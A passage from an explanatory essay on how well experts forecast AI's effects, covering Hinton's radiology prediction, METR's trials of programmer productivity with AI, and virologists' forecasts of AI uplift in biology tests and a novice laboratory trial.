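Hinton argued that a program could get "a lot more experience" than a doctor, according to a slightly paraphrased quotation in the forum post *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* This was a sensible argument about images, since a computer can study more scans than any radiologist sees in a career. Deep learning had also improved quickly since 2012, when Hinton and two students won a major contest in recognising photographs.

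For his advice to follow, Hinton also had to assume that radiologists did little besides read scans, and that hospitals would not want more scans read as reading them became cheaper. Gans separates the prediction about diagnosis, which he thinks fell within Hinton's expertise, from the advice about training, which depended on much that did not. Mistaken advice could also have done lasting harm, because an American doctor needs about five years after medical school to qualify in radiology. Hospitals that stopped training in 2016 would have had no new radiologists for years after they noticed the mistake.

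### The software by 2026

Imaging software has spread quickly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise medical devices before companies can sell them. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts about 1,600 that use AI, with radiology well ahead of other specialties. According to GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a press release from a software company about its founder's study, radiology accounted for 1,094 of 1,430 authorisations up to the end of 2025. The FDA authorised 331 AI devices in 2025, up from an average of fewer than two a year between 1995 and 2014. These figures count only authorisations, and hospitals don't have to buy or use an authorised device.

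There is much less evidence of how well these devices work. Many reach the market once the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study of 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared in this way. The study could link only 34 of them to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward from the start. Researchers had tested three of the devices for effects on patients, such as deaths or readmissions to hospital. Only about 1% of the radiology devices were linked to a prospective trial.

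Some of the best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial in which researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening or screening with AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, AI scored each mammogram for risk, and two radiologists read only the riskiest while one read the rest. Results published in 2025 showed that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and needed 44% fewer readings. In January 2026 the researchers reported that cancers appearing between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76).

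The trial strongly supports using AI to assist with this one type of image. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial did not test AI alone. In American clinics, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading for AI to replace.

Results elsewhere are more mixed. Álvaro Palazón, a radiologist in Alicante, says in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos* that AI reads emergency chest and bone X-rays about as well as an ordinary radiologist, but less well than a specialist in those images. It sometimes mistakes a nipple for a possible tumour, which can lead to more tests. El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo* argues that Hinton was right that AI would match or exceed doctors, and notes that people make errors in an estimated 3 to 5% of imaging diagnoses. But one of its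 main examples, an analysis of 43 trials in which AI helped doctors find more polyps, is about colonoscopy, which radiologists do not normally perform.

### The radiologists by 2026

American radiologists have not disappeared. The figures below on how many there are and on their caseloads come from Fortune (2026), which interviewed the health economist Christoph Herpfer. Those on pay and training come from an article by Deena Mousa that Gans quotes.

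| Measure in the United States | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Active radiologists | up about 10% | ten years to 2026 |
| Case loads | up 25% | 2018 to early 2025 |
| Average income | up 48%, to $520,000 | 2015 to 2025 |
| Training posts offered | up 4%, to a record 1,208 | 2024 to 2025 |

Gans's claim that radiologists are thriving is only partly true. Consumer prices rose by roughly 36% between 2015 and 2025, so the real increase in their pay was closer to 9%. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist who co-founded a company that sells AI to the profession, told Fortune that radiologists were burning out because they had more scans to read and were paid less for each.

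The profession will probably keep growing, though slowly. El Espectador reports a projected increase of at least 26% over three decades, which at the lower end is less than 1% a year. Technologists, the staff who operate the scanners, are also in short supply. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, puts the shortage in the San Francisco Bay Area at 600. This shortage is evidence of demand for scans, but not direct evidence of demand for the doctors who read them.

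### Reading an image and doing the job

Mousa estimates that diagnosis takes only about a third of radiologists' time. Radiologists also supervise scans, discuss results with other doctors, teach, and change how a scan will be done if the request is unsuitable. Some treat patients directly, for example by using live images to guide a tube into a blood vessel.

A simple calculation shows how much these duties protect the job. Suppose reading takes a share *s* of radiologists' time, AI cuts reading time by a share *c*, and the number of scans grows by a share *g*. If the other duties grow in line with the number of scans, the number of radiologists that hospitals need changes by a factor of (1 + *g*)(1 − *sc*). Take *s* as one third and *g* as 25%, the recent growth in case loads:

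- if AI halves reading time, hospitals need about 4% more radiologists;
- if AI does all the reading, they need about 17% fewer.

Other duties and rising demand can therefore outweigh a large saving in reading time. But at this rate of growth they would not have fully protected radiologists if AI had taken over all the reading, so part of the explanation must be that it did not.

One obstacle has been that most radiology models look for a single finding in a single type of image. A hospital might have one model for rib fractures and another for lung nodules, and someone must still choose between them. A radiologist checking a scan for a broken rib may also notice a tumour. Gans adds that developers need huge numbers of correctly labelled images, which are hard to collect for rare conditions. More general models may eventually remove the first obstacle. Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊*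 (September 2026) reported that the journal *Science* had published a paper on one from the Chinese company Alibaba, but publication does not show that such a model can replace a radiologist in ordinary practice.

Liability is another obstacle. A fault in widely used software could harm thousands of patients, many more than one careless doctor would, so insurers are reluctant to cover diagnosis without a doctor. American developers may also need new approval after they retrain a model. Ángel Morales, a Spanish radiologist, told Xataka that European law forbids replacing radiologists because it requires them to supervise diagnostic AI. But the duties for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so they explain little of what happened before 2026.

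Supervising AI is also difficult for radiologists. Curtis Langlotz, who directs a centre for medical imaging and AI at Stanford, points out in El Espectador that even a system more reliable than an expert will make some mistakes that people would not. The radiologist must find these among many correct answers, so having a doctor check every result saves less work than the system's accuracy might suggest.

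### Hinton's correction

In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* repeats this account. His claim that he meant only image analysis fits poorly with his 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, which concerns the whole job.

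Hinton was more candid in a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He called it a "bad prediction" and gave two reasons. Demand for health care is elastic, meaning that people use much more of it when it becomes cheaper, so faster reading led to more scans. He had also based his idea of a radiologist on one unusual former student, who did not particularly like people and did nothing but interpret scans.

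The explanation based on demand may be only partly right. Fortune points out that Americans have grown older and more of them have health insurance, both of which would increase the number of scans even without AI. Nobody in these accounts has measured how many extra scans happened because AI made reading them cheaper.

Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulting on a few difficult ones. He said he did not know whether there would be more or fewer radiologists than today. He also said that about a hundred systems for interpreting scans had been approved. That seems far too low given the FDA's list, though some of the radiology devices on it do other things.

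Hinton can fairly claim to have foreseen the direction of image analysis when many doctors did not. But he said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2021 it plainly had not done so across radiology as a whole. By autumn 2026, when his ten years run out, AI matches or helps radiologists on some well-studied tasks, but many other tasks lack good trials. Gans's distinction therefore slightly understates Hinton's error. His prediction was also too early on the question within his own field, and an expert on neural networks could have anticipated the shortage of labelled images.

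Hinton could have corrected his picture of the job more easily. Gans admits that he found the argument compelling when he heard it. For their book *Prediction Machines*, he and his co-authors later looked into what radiologists do, and concluded that people would keep at least five roles in medical imaging in the short and medium term. Hinton could have discovered this in 2016 without predicting the future of AI, by asking a few radiologists what their work involved.

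### How far two stories can take us

Lee underestimated AI because he judged AlphaGo by its play at one point in time and missed how fast it was improving. Hinton treated one task, reading scans, as the whole of a radiologist's job, and so expected too much of AI. Since experts can err in either direction, we can't correct their predictions simply by assuming that they underestimate AI or that they overestimate it.

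People remember these two predictions because they were wrong, while hardly anyone repeats Hajin Lee's remark that the match was even. The two cases therefore cannot show how often experts make either mistake.

*The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026), published by the conservative American outlet Townhall, uses Hinton's mistake to argue against heavy regulation of AI. But Hinton was wrong about jobs in one profession, and most proposals to regulate AI do not depend on that prediction. If experts forecast AI badly, they may also miss dangers, as Lee underestimated AlphaGo's strength.

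Gans argues more carefully, comparing radiologists to the canaries that miners once used to detect poisonous gas. Radiologists' jobs seemed especially exposed to AI, so their survival should make us more confident that AI will not displace other workers. This would follow if other workers had similar protection. Hinton expects AI to replace call-centre staff, because customers will not make many more complaints when complaints become cheaper to answer. His interviewer replied that when AI takes over password resets, staff can spend longer on difficult calls. Neither gave figures, but a company can replace call-centre staff without a medical licence or FDA approval, so the survival of radiologists' jobs is weak evidence that call-centre staff will keep theirs.

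## Programmers estimating their own gain from AI

In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measured how AI affected the speed of a group of experienced programmers. It made them slower, though they believed it had made them faster. They misjudged this even though programmers who use AI seem much better placed to judge it than Lee Sedol or Hinton were, since they know both the job and the tool. Lee had never watched a program like AlphaGo develop, and Hinton had never worked as a radiologist.

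The tools have improved a lot since then, and METR thinks programmers probably work faster with AI now. The trial is still useful as a test of whether skilled people can tell how much AI is helping them.

### The trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised controlled trial with 16 developers. The developers had contributed to their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards.

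The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with AI and without it. The researchers then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether AI was allowed for each task. The developers finished 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and spent two hours on each on average. When they used AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running language models that were among the best at the time.

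Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

The researchers also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, and offered them money for accurate forecasts. On average, the economists expected AI to save 39% of the time and the machine-learning experts expected 38%. Not one of the machine-learning experts predicted a slowdown. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the averages work out as follows:

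| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 80 |
| Measurement | 119 |

Even after finishing the work, the developers gave an estimate that was 39 minutes off the measurement. The machine-learning experts, despite knowing how AI systems are built, were further off than the developers and about as far off as the economists. Both groups may have relied on earlier results. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, traces the most repeated figure, a 55% gain in speed, to a single two-hour exercise run by GitHub, which sells the tool it was testing.

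The 19% comes from a statistical model that allows for how hard each task was:

log *T* = *α* + *β*·*A* + *δ*·log *F*.

Here *T* is the time taken, *A* is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, and *F* is the developer's own forecast of the time without AI. The effect of allowing AI is *e*^*β* − 1, so a slowdown of 19% means *β* is about 0.17. Adjusting for *F* matters because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. Without the adjustment, the gap between the two averages would be 34%.

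### Nobody sees the other outcome

A developer who spends 119 minutes on a task with AI can time that work, but she has to estimate how long the task would have taken without AI, because she never did it that way. If she believes that AI saved her 20%, she must think it would have taken about 149 minutes (119 / 0.8), when it would really have taken 100.

Practice did not correct the developers' estimates because they lacked good feedback, which is one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition. Programming gives plenty of feedback on whether code works, but almost none on whether the same code would have been quicker to write by hand, because nobody does the same task twice from the same starting point. METR didn't observe any task done both ways either, so it could estimate the difference only by comparing averages across many tasks randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI.

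A developer could hardly have measured AI's effect from her own records. Each developer finished about fifteen tasks, and forecast task lengths across the whole study had a standard deviation of more than an hour. If one person's tasks varied that much, chance alone would typically shift the difference between her average times with and without AI by over half an hour, while the real effect was about twenty minutes. The comparison is even less reliable in ordinary work, because people choose AI for the tasks where they expect it to help.

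The experience of working with AI may also mislead programmers about their gain. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing requests, waiting and checking the results. Some said that working this way felt like less effort, though one noticed no difference. Nate Rush, who co-led the trial, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study "does not fully speak to" why the developers' perceptions differed from the measurements.

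Other studies found similar gaps. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026) tracked 703 code repositories at a Norwegian public-sector IT organisation over two years. Staff who used AI reported feeling more productive, but their activity did not rise significantly. They may have been right, since counting code changes is a poor measure of useful work. Wittig (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the wider literature and found a stronger positive pattern in developers' perceptions than in objective measurements. Laypeople also overestimated the time AI saved them on tasks of a few minutes, so professional skill evidently offers little protection against this error.

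### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined twenty possible causes. They found some evidence for five and evidence against six, and could not settle the other nine.

Over-optimism was one likely cause of the slowdown. Developers could choose not to use AI even when the rules allowed it, so it should not have slowed them down if they had known when it would. They also knew their projects extremely well, so AI had less to contribute, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they had most experience with. The size of the projects also caused trouble. One developer said that AI made odd changes in other parts of the code, which he then had to find and remove.

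AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions in Cursor, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to its code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he deleted everything and did it himself. Finally, much of what the developers knew had never been written down, so AI didn't have it. For example, a strange-looking line might have to stay because older data depended on it. The trial had too few developers to show how much each cause contributed.

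There is fairly good evidence against some mundane explanations for the slowdown. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer with it. In 54 recordings of tasks where AI was forbidden, the researchers found only three cases of cheating. Timing the work from the recordings gave almost the same slowdown as the developers' own time records.

One unconfirmed explanation is that developers gave up speed for comfort, knowingly or not. After the study, 69% of them kept using Cursor. They may have been right to like it, but that would not make their time estimates more accurate.

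### How far the result reaches

Sixteen people is a small sample. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the true average effect could have been slight. About a quarter of the developers seem to have worked faster with AI.

It was also unusually hard for AI to help in this setting. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) compares the trial with three field experiments at large companies, in which 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks with an AI assistant, and the less experienced gained most. The number of completed tasks is an imperfect measure, because developers can split one job into several. But the contrast is a good reason not to apply METR's figure to beginners or new projects.

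Another objection is that the developers had not learned to use the tools, since only 44% had used Cursor before. However, those who had were slowed down about as much as the rest, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours did work faster with AI. That may be because the skill takes a long time to learn or because he had become slower without AI, but a single case may also be chance.

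These objections limit what the trial shows about AI's effect on programmers in general. They are a much weaker excuse for the developers' estimates, which were about these same tasks and tools. If unfamiliar software was slowing them down, they could in principle have noticed. A better defence is that some of them may have been thinking of effort or quality when the researchers asked about time.

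### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. By then many programmers were using agents, AI tools such as Claude Code that carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, announced in February 2026 that the new data were an unreliable guide to AI's current effect. METR (2026) nevertheless published the raw estimates:

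| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include no effect.

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. Another did none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Agents also made time harder to record, because developers would start one on a task and do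 something else while it ran.

A hypothetical example shows how much the missing tasks could matter. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them but doesn't affect the rest. AI would save her 25% of her time overall. If she keeps four of the five that AI speeds up out of the experiment, the measured saving on the remaining six tasks falls to about 8%.

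METR therefore thinks that its new estimates are probably too low and that developers were likely to be faster with AI by early 2026. METR also relies on conversations with participants, but these are weaker evidence because the first trial showed how wrong participants' impressions can be. A refusal to work without AI doesn't prove that AI saves time either, since most developers in the first trial kept using a tool that had slowed them down. The argument from missing tasks is stronger, but it holds only if developers know which of their tasks AI speeds up most.

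### Ranking tasks and judging the overall level

Developers do seem to know this, at least roughly. In the first trial, Becker and colleagues compared tasks by how much time the developers had expected to save. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected to save about a third or more. The less they expected to save, the greater the slowdown.

An independent reanalysis of the second experiment weakly supports the same conclusion. The analyst estimated that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the others. However, the analyst gave no margins of error and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a larger difference. AI can also save an hour only on tasks that would otherwise take at least that long, so it may simply help more with long tasks.

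A developer can correctly rank tasks by how much AI will help and still greatly overestimate the gain on each one. Suppose she expects AI to save 40% of her time on one task and 10% on another, but it makes no difference to the first and makes the second take 25% longer. Her ranking will help if she has to choose which of the two to give to AI. But she can't use it to decide whether to use AI at all, and since she expects a saving on both tasks, she will probably use it on both and lose time.

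The difference may come from feedback. A developer can see AI finish one task at the first attempt and fail repeatedly at another, so she learns which kinds of task suit it. But she never sees how long she would have taken alone, so she can't learn how much AI changes her overall speed. If her employer asks how many programmers the company will need next year, the answer depends on that overall change.

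### What technical workers say now

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

Gains in speed and value can differ because people take on new tasks when AI makes them quick. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of her week using AI to build a website that would have taken thirty times as long by hand. Without AI, her week's work would have taken 3.9 weeks (0.9 + 0.1 × 30). But if she would not have built the website without AI, her work may be worth hardly more than before.

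The value of extra code also depends on the rest of a researcher's work. In a separate note, METR (2026) asks how much more value a researcher creates by producing eight times as much code. In one simple economic model, value is proportional to *C*^*a* × *N*^(1 − *a*), where *C* is code, *N* is all other work and *a* is the weight of code. If code has a weight of one third and the other work stays the same, eight times the code only doubles the value.

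Even the lower figures in the survey are open to doubt. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer. Seven respondents claimed on at least two questions that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could inspect the public output of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. The median respondent also recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, close to what the developers in the first trial had expected even though AI was slowing them down. But the survey respondents were different people doing different work, so their memory could still be correct.

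METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They knew about the earlier trial, and METR weakly leans towards thinking this made their answers more accurate. They may instead have overcorrected, or their work may have suited AI less well. METR recommends that future surveys ask managers or productivity researchers, who might give less biased answers. Managers see a whole team's output, but they can't see what the team would have produced without AI.

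### Measuring work instead of asking

METR (2026) also tried a method that does not depend on workers' impressions. It took 5,305 records of work that seven of its staff did with Claude Code in January 2026, and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Compared with the time the staff had spent, these estimates implied time savings of 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. The staff's own estimates were lower. The method leaves out work done without AI, so it can overstate the overall gain. Someone who works four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is only 2.5 times as productive overall. The method also probably overestimates how long tasks would have taken by hand. METR treats the results as a rough upper limit, so the staff's lower estimates do not show that they had begun to underestimate their gain.

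Studies of whole companies find large increases in code and much smaller ones in finished software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms up to March 2026 to compare early adopters of AI with firms that adopted it later or not at all. After firms adopted agents, their programmers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. The number of completed tasks and projects did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviewing had become a bottleneck, as colleagues took longer to check each change and sent more changes back. The comparison assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have developed in similar ways.

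Researchers at MIT and Wharton found a bigger gap among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. According to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, AI agents that worked alongside a developer increased lines of code by 741% but software releases by only 20%.

None of these figures can replace the 19%, because they measure output and not the time a fixed task takes. They do suggest another way programmers could misjudge AI. Someone who says it helps her write code much faster may now be right, but she could still overestimate what her firm gains, because she spends her day at the stage where AI helps most and the firm earns nothing from the code until somebody has checked and released it.

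## Virologists forecasting what AI can do in virology

In two surveys, virologists and other biologists made forecasts about AI in their own field that could soon be checked. In the first, the median respondent thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a written test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. In the second, virologists predicted how many beginners would complete a set of laboratory tasks with and without AI, and their forecasts were several times too high.

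The Forecasting Research Institute published the first survey in July 2025, in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. In both surveys, it questioned superforecasters as well as specialists. Unlike METR's programmers, who judged their own speed, the respondents predicted results that somebody else would measure.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

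SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the organisation, which works on preventing pandemics, built a virology test for AI. Researchers in a laboratory often need to know why an experiment has failed, but many science tests for AI resemble exams. Sixty-eight virologists wrote more than 500 questions, many with an image, about problems from their own work. After other experts had checked each question without knowing who wrote it, and SecureBio had dropped those that non-experts could answer by searching the web, 322 remained.

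SecureBio then gave each virologist questions that matched the skills they had listed. The virologists averaged 22.1%, while o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. These scores come from different sets of questions, but when SecureBio compared o3 with the virologists on the same questions, o3 beat 94% of them.

The virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own speciality, under strict scoring. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), who used the same test in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, explain that each question offers between four and ten statements, from which people must pick out all the true ones. If a question has six statements and mistakes are independent, someone who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time will get the whole question right about 23% of the time (0.78⁶), while someone who is right 87% of the time will do so about 43% of the time.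 The virologists may therefore have known a good deal more than their score suggests, and o3 may have been only moderately better on each statement.

The answers counted as correct were those a few virologists had agreed on. SecureBio thinks individual experts did badly because they often missed this consensus, whereas a language model has learned from the written advice of the whole field. DellaVigna and Pope similarly found that the average of academics' forecasts was more accurate than nearly every individual's forecast.

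### More than five years out

The survey's 46 experts included heads of leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at think tanks. Most had a doctorate, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory research. They and 22 superforecasters estimated when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the test. The median answer was after 2030, according to the abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, so at least half of the respondents were off by more than five years.

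Superforecasters made the same mistake as specialists, so neither expertise in virology nor skill at forecasting prevented it. Part of the problem was that hardly anyone knew what existing models could do. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, already did better than the median virologist on the test, which surprised even the people who made it. A forecaster who didn't know that AI had passed the typical virologist would naturally expect it to need years to match the best team.

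Virologists could have learned more by using the models. When SecureBio asked some of the test's participants whether a model that did well on such problems would speed up their research, almost all expected large gains, but none was using language models in their work. These participants may not have answered the survey, but if the survey's respondents were similar, they had as little experience with AI as Lee Sedol had with AlphaGo.

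### Beginners in a laboratory

A model that answers experts' questions well may still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested this in the summer of 2025 with a randomised controlled trial (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the latest language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the usual safety filters.

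The participants worked for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. They had a goal for each task but no instructions or help from other people. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks that together model the work of making a virus. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed all three (6.6%), as did four of the 77 who also had language models (5.2%).

Before the results came in, 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters predicted both figures. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the medians in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The ratio in the last column shows how much each group expected language models to multiply the success rate.

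| Group | Internet alone | With language models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters. Every group overestimated how much language models would help, and the virologists' forecasts were furthest from both results.

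### Misjudging the beginners

The virologists overestimated the success rate of the group with language models by 34.8 percentage points. About two-thirds of that error, 23.4 points, came from overestimating how well people would do without AI. The other 11.4 points came from expecting AI to raise the success rate by ten points, when the group with AI did slightly worse than the group without it.

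For superforecasters, the same calculation gives 1.4 percentage points for the beginners and 9.4 for AI. So the virologists and superforecasters were about equally wrong about what AI would add, and the virologists did worse overall because they misjudged how hard their own work is for a beginner. If we compare ratios instead of percentage points, the virologists were closer on what AI would add.

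Parry and colleagues do not make this calculation, and it is only an inference from group medians. If one virologist expected AI to raise the success rate from 10% to 40%, a second from 30% to 90%, and a third expected it to stay at 40%, the group's medians would be 30% and 40%. The ratio of those medians is 1.3, although the median of the three virologists' own ratios is 3. The ratio also depends on who is in the group. Combining the virologists with the biosecurity experts gives medians of 20% and 40%, so the specialists as a whole expected AI to double the success rate, as the superforecasters did.

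The trial provides much stronger evidence about the beginners' ability than about AI's effect on it. If beginners had a 30% chance of finishing with the internet alone, a group of 76 would produce five or fewer successes less than once in a million trials. But so few people succeeded in either group that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. That includes both the virologists' 1.3 and the superforecasters' 2.0, so the trial can't rule out either. It does count against the superforecasters' forecast of a 16% success rate with language models, because a true rate that high would produce four or fewer successes in only about four trials in a thousand.

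The trial's planners made a similar mistake. To decide how many participants they needed, they assumed that 18.8% would succeed with the internet alone and 40.4% with language models. Hong and colleagues write that novices found the work considerably harder than expert consultation and a pilot had suggested. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), says that novices' ability had been "a major point of disagreement" until then.

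Experts were too optimistic about beginners overall, but they also misjudged which parts of the work beginners would find hard. They expected growing cells to be difficult to learn without a teacher, because people usually pick it up by watching somebody do it. More than half of the participants who had only the internet succeeded at it, many more than the planners had expected. The other two core tasks were much harder than expected, with success rates of 18% and 12%.

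Neither study tested why. People may forget how quickly chances shrink when several things must go right. Giving a beginner a two-in-three chance at each of three tasks sounds cautious, and it implies about a 30% chance of completing all three if the tasks are independent. The virologists probably also had the wrong beginners in mind. The beginners they meet at work have usually chosen the subject and can ask a supervisor when they get stuck. Hardly any virologists have watched a student from another field work alone for eight weeks with only a web browser for help, so they have had little feedback on how well such students do.

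### How much 17 virologists can show

None of the differences between the groups of forecasters was statistically significant. If virologists did not differ from the other respondents, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear by chance about 18% of the time in forecasts for the internet-only group and 6.5% of the time in forecasts for the group with language models. Parry and colleagues also resampled the answers thousands of times to see how much the medians depended on particular people. In over 75% of these samples, superforecasters had the lowest median, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. Parry and colleagues call this order robust, which seems too strong because up to a quarter of the samples gave a different order.

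Another result from Parry and colleagues supports the order better. They scored everybody on twelve questions with known answers, and the 15 most accurate people were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the top 15 would include no virologists only about 1.5% of the time. However, the choice of 15 was arbitrary, as they admit, and all twelve questions came from the same survey, so people who were wrong about beginners in general would have lost points repeatedly.

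Superforecasters may also have done well partly because they are sceptical. Someone who expects little from both beginners and AI will forecast well when results are low, whatever the reason. The same scepticism leads to poor forecasts when AI advances quickly, as it did for superforecasters in the first survey. One trial is not enough to distinguish scepticism from good judgement about laboratories.

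The overestimate of AI's effect is less surprising. *Forecasting Social Science*, an analysis of 100 research projects and 53,298 forecasts, found that people on average overestimated the effects of treatments, although their average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be large. This tendency would inflate virologists' forecasts of how many people would succeed with language models, but it would not explain why they expected 30% to succeed without them.

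### Why high scores did not help at the bench

AI can do better on a test than experts predicted and still help beginners in the laboratory less than they predicted, because the two make different demands on the user. In the Virology Capabilities Test, an expert has already identified the problem, described it in the right terms and often supplied a picture. A beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, decide what to ask, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* compares this difference to the one between memorising a driver's manual and driving well.

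If that explanation is right, language models should help beginners much more with written work. Zhang and colleagues found that they do. Beginners who used the same generation of models to answer biology questions and do computer tasks were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with models also beat experts without them on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. However, the study had only 57 participants, some of whom had experience evaluating language models, and the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

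Even on written tasks, a model working alone often scored higher than a beginner using one, so people must sometimes have failed to ask for the right answer or rejected it when they got it. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the group with language models never gave them an image, although image questions made up about two-thirds of the virology test. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because much of the work is easier to learn by copying someone than by reading.

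Over the eight weeks, people with language models became less convinced that the models had helped them, while people without language models became more convinced that the models would have helped. The second group was estimating a benefit it had never experienced, and perhaps blamed its difficulties on the lack of AI.

The language models seemed to help a little. Participants who had them were more successful at four of the five tasks in the trial, including two outside the core three, and got further in most of the steps. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that language models multiply success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit). They chose this analysis after the main one had found too few successes, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

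### From the laboratory to the risk of an epidemic

The institute had asked about tests and laboratories because governments want to know whether AI makes a man-made epidemic more likely. In the first survey, the median expert put the annual risk of a man-made epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the top team on the virology test. AI had already matched that team by the time the institute published these figures. If the experts meant the 1.5% literally, they should by then have thought the risk was five times as high.

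There is little sign that they did. The second survey took place after the first had been published, and its median forecast for an outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The second survey had different respondents and also counted outbreaks that caused at least $1 trillion in damage, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. But perhaps the test score seemed less alarming once AI had reached it and nothing had visibly changed.

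Accuracy about the trial also made little difference to people's views on the larger question. Among the 15 best forecasters of the trial, the median estimate of the risk was 0.18%. The middle half of all respondents gave answers between 0.005% and 1%, a 200-fold range that is far wider than the difference between 0.18% and 0.3%. When 65 respondents learned the results and answered again, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. This was a reasonable response to a trial of harmless tasks in a fully equipped laboratory, because someone who wanted to cause an epidemic would face many other obstacles and might not be a beginner.

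### What has changed since 2025

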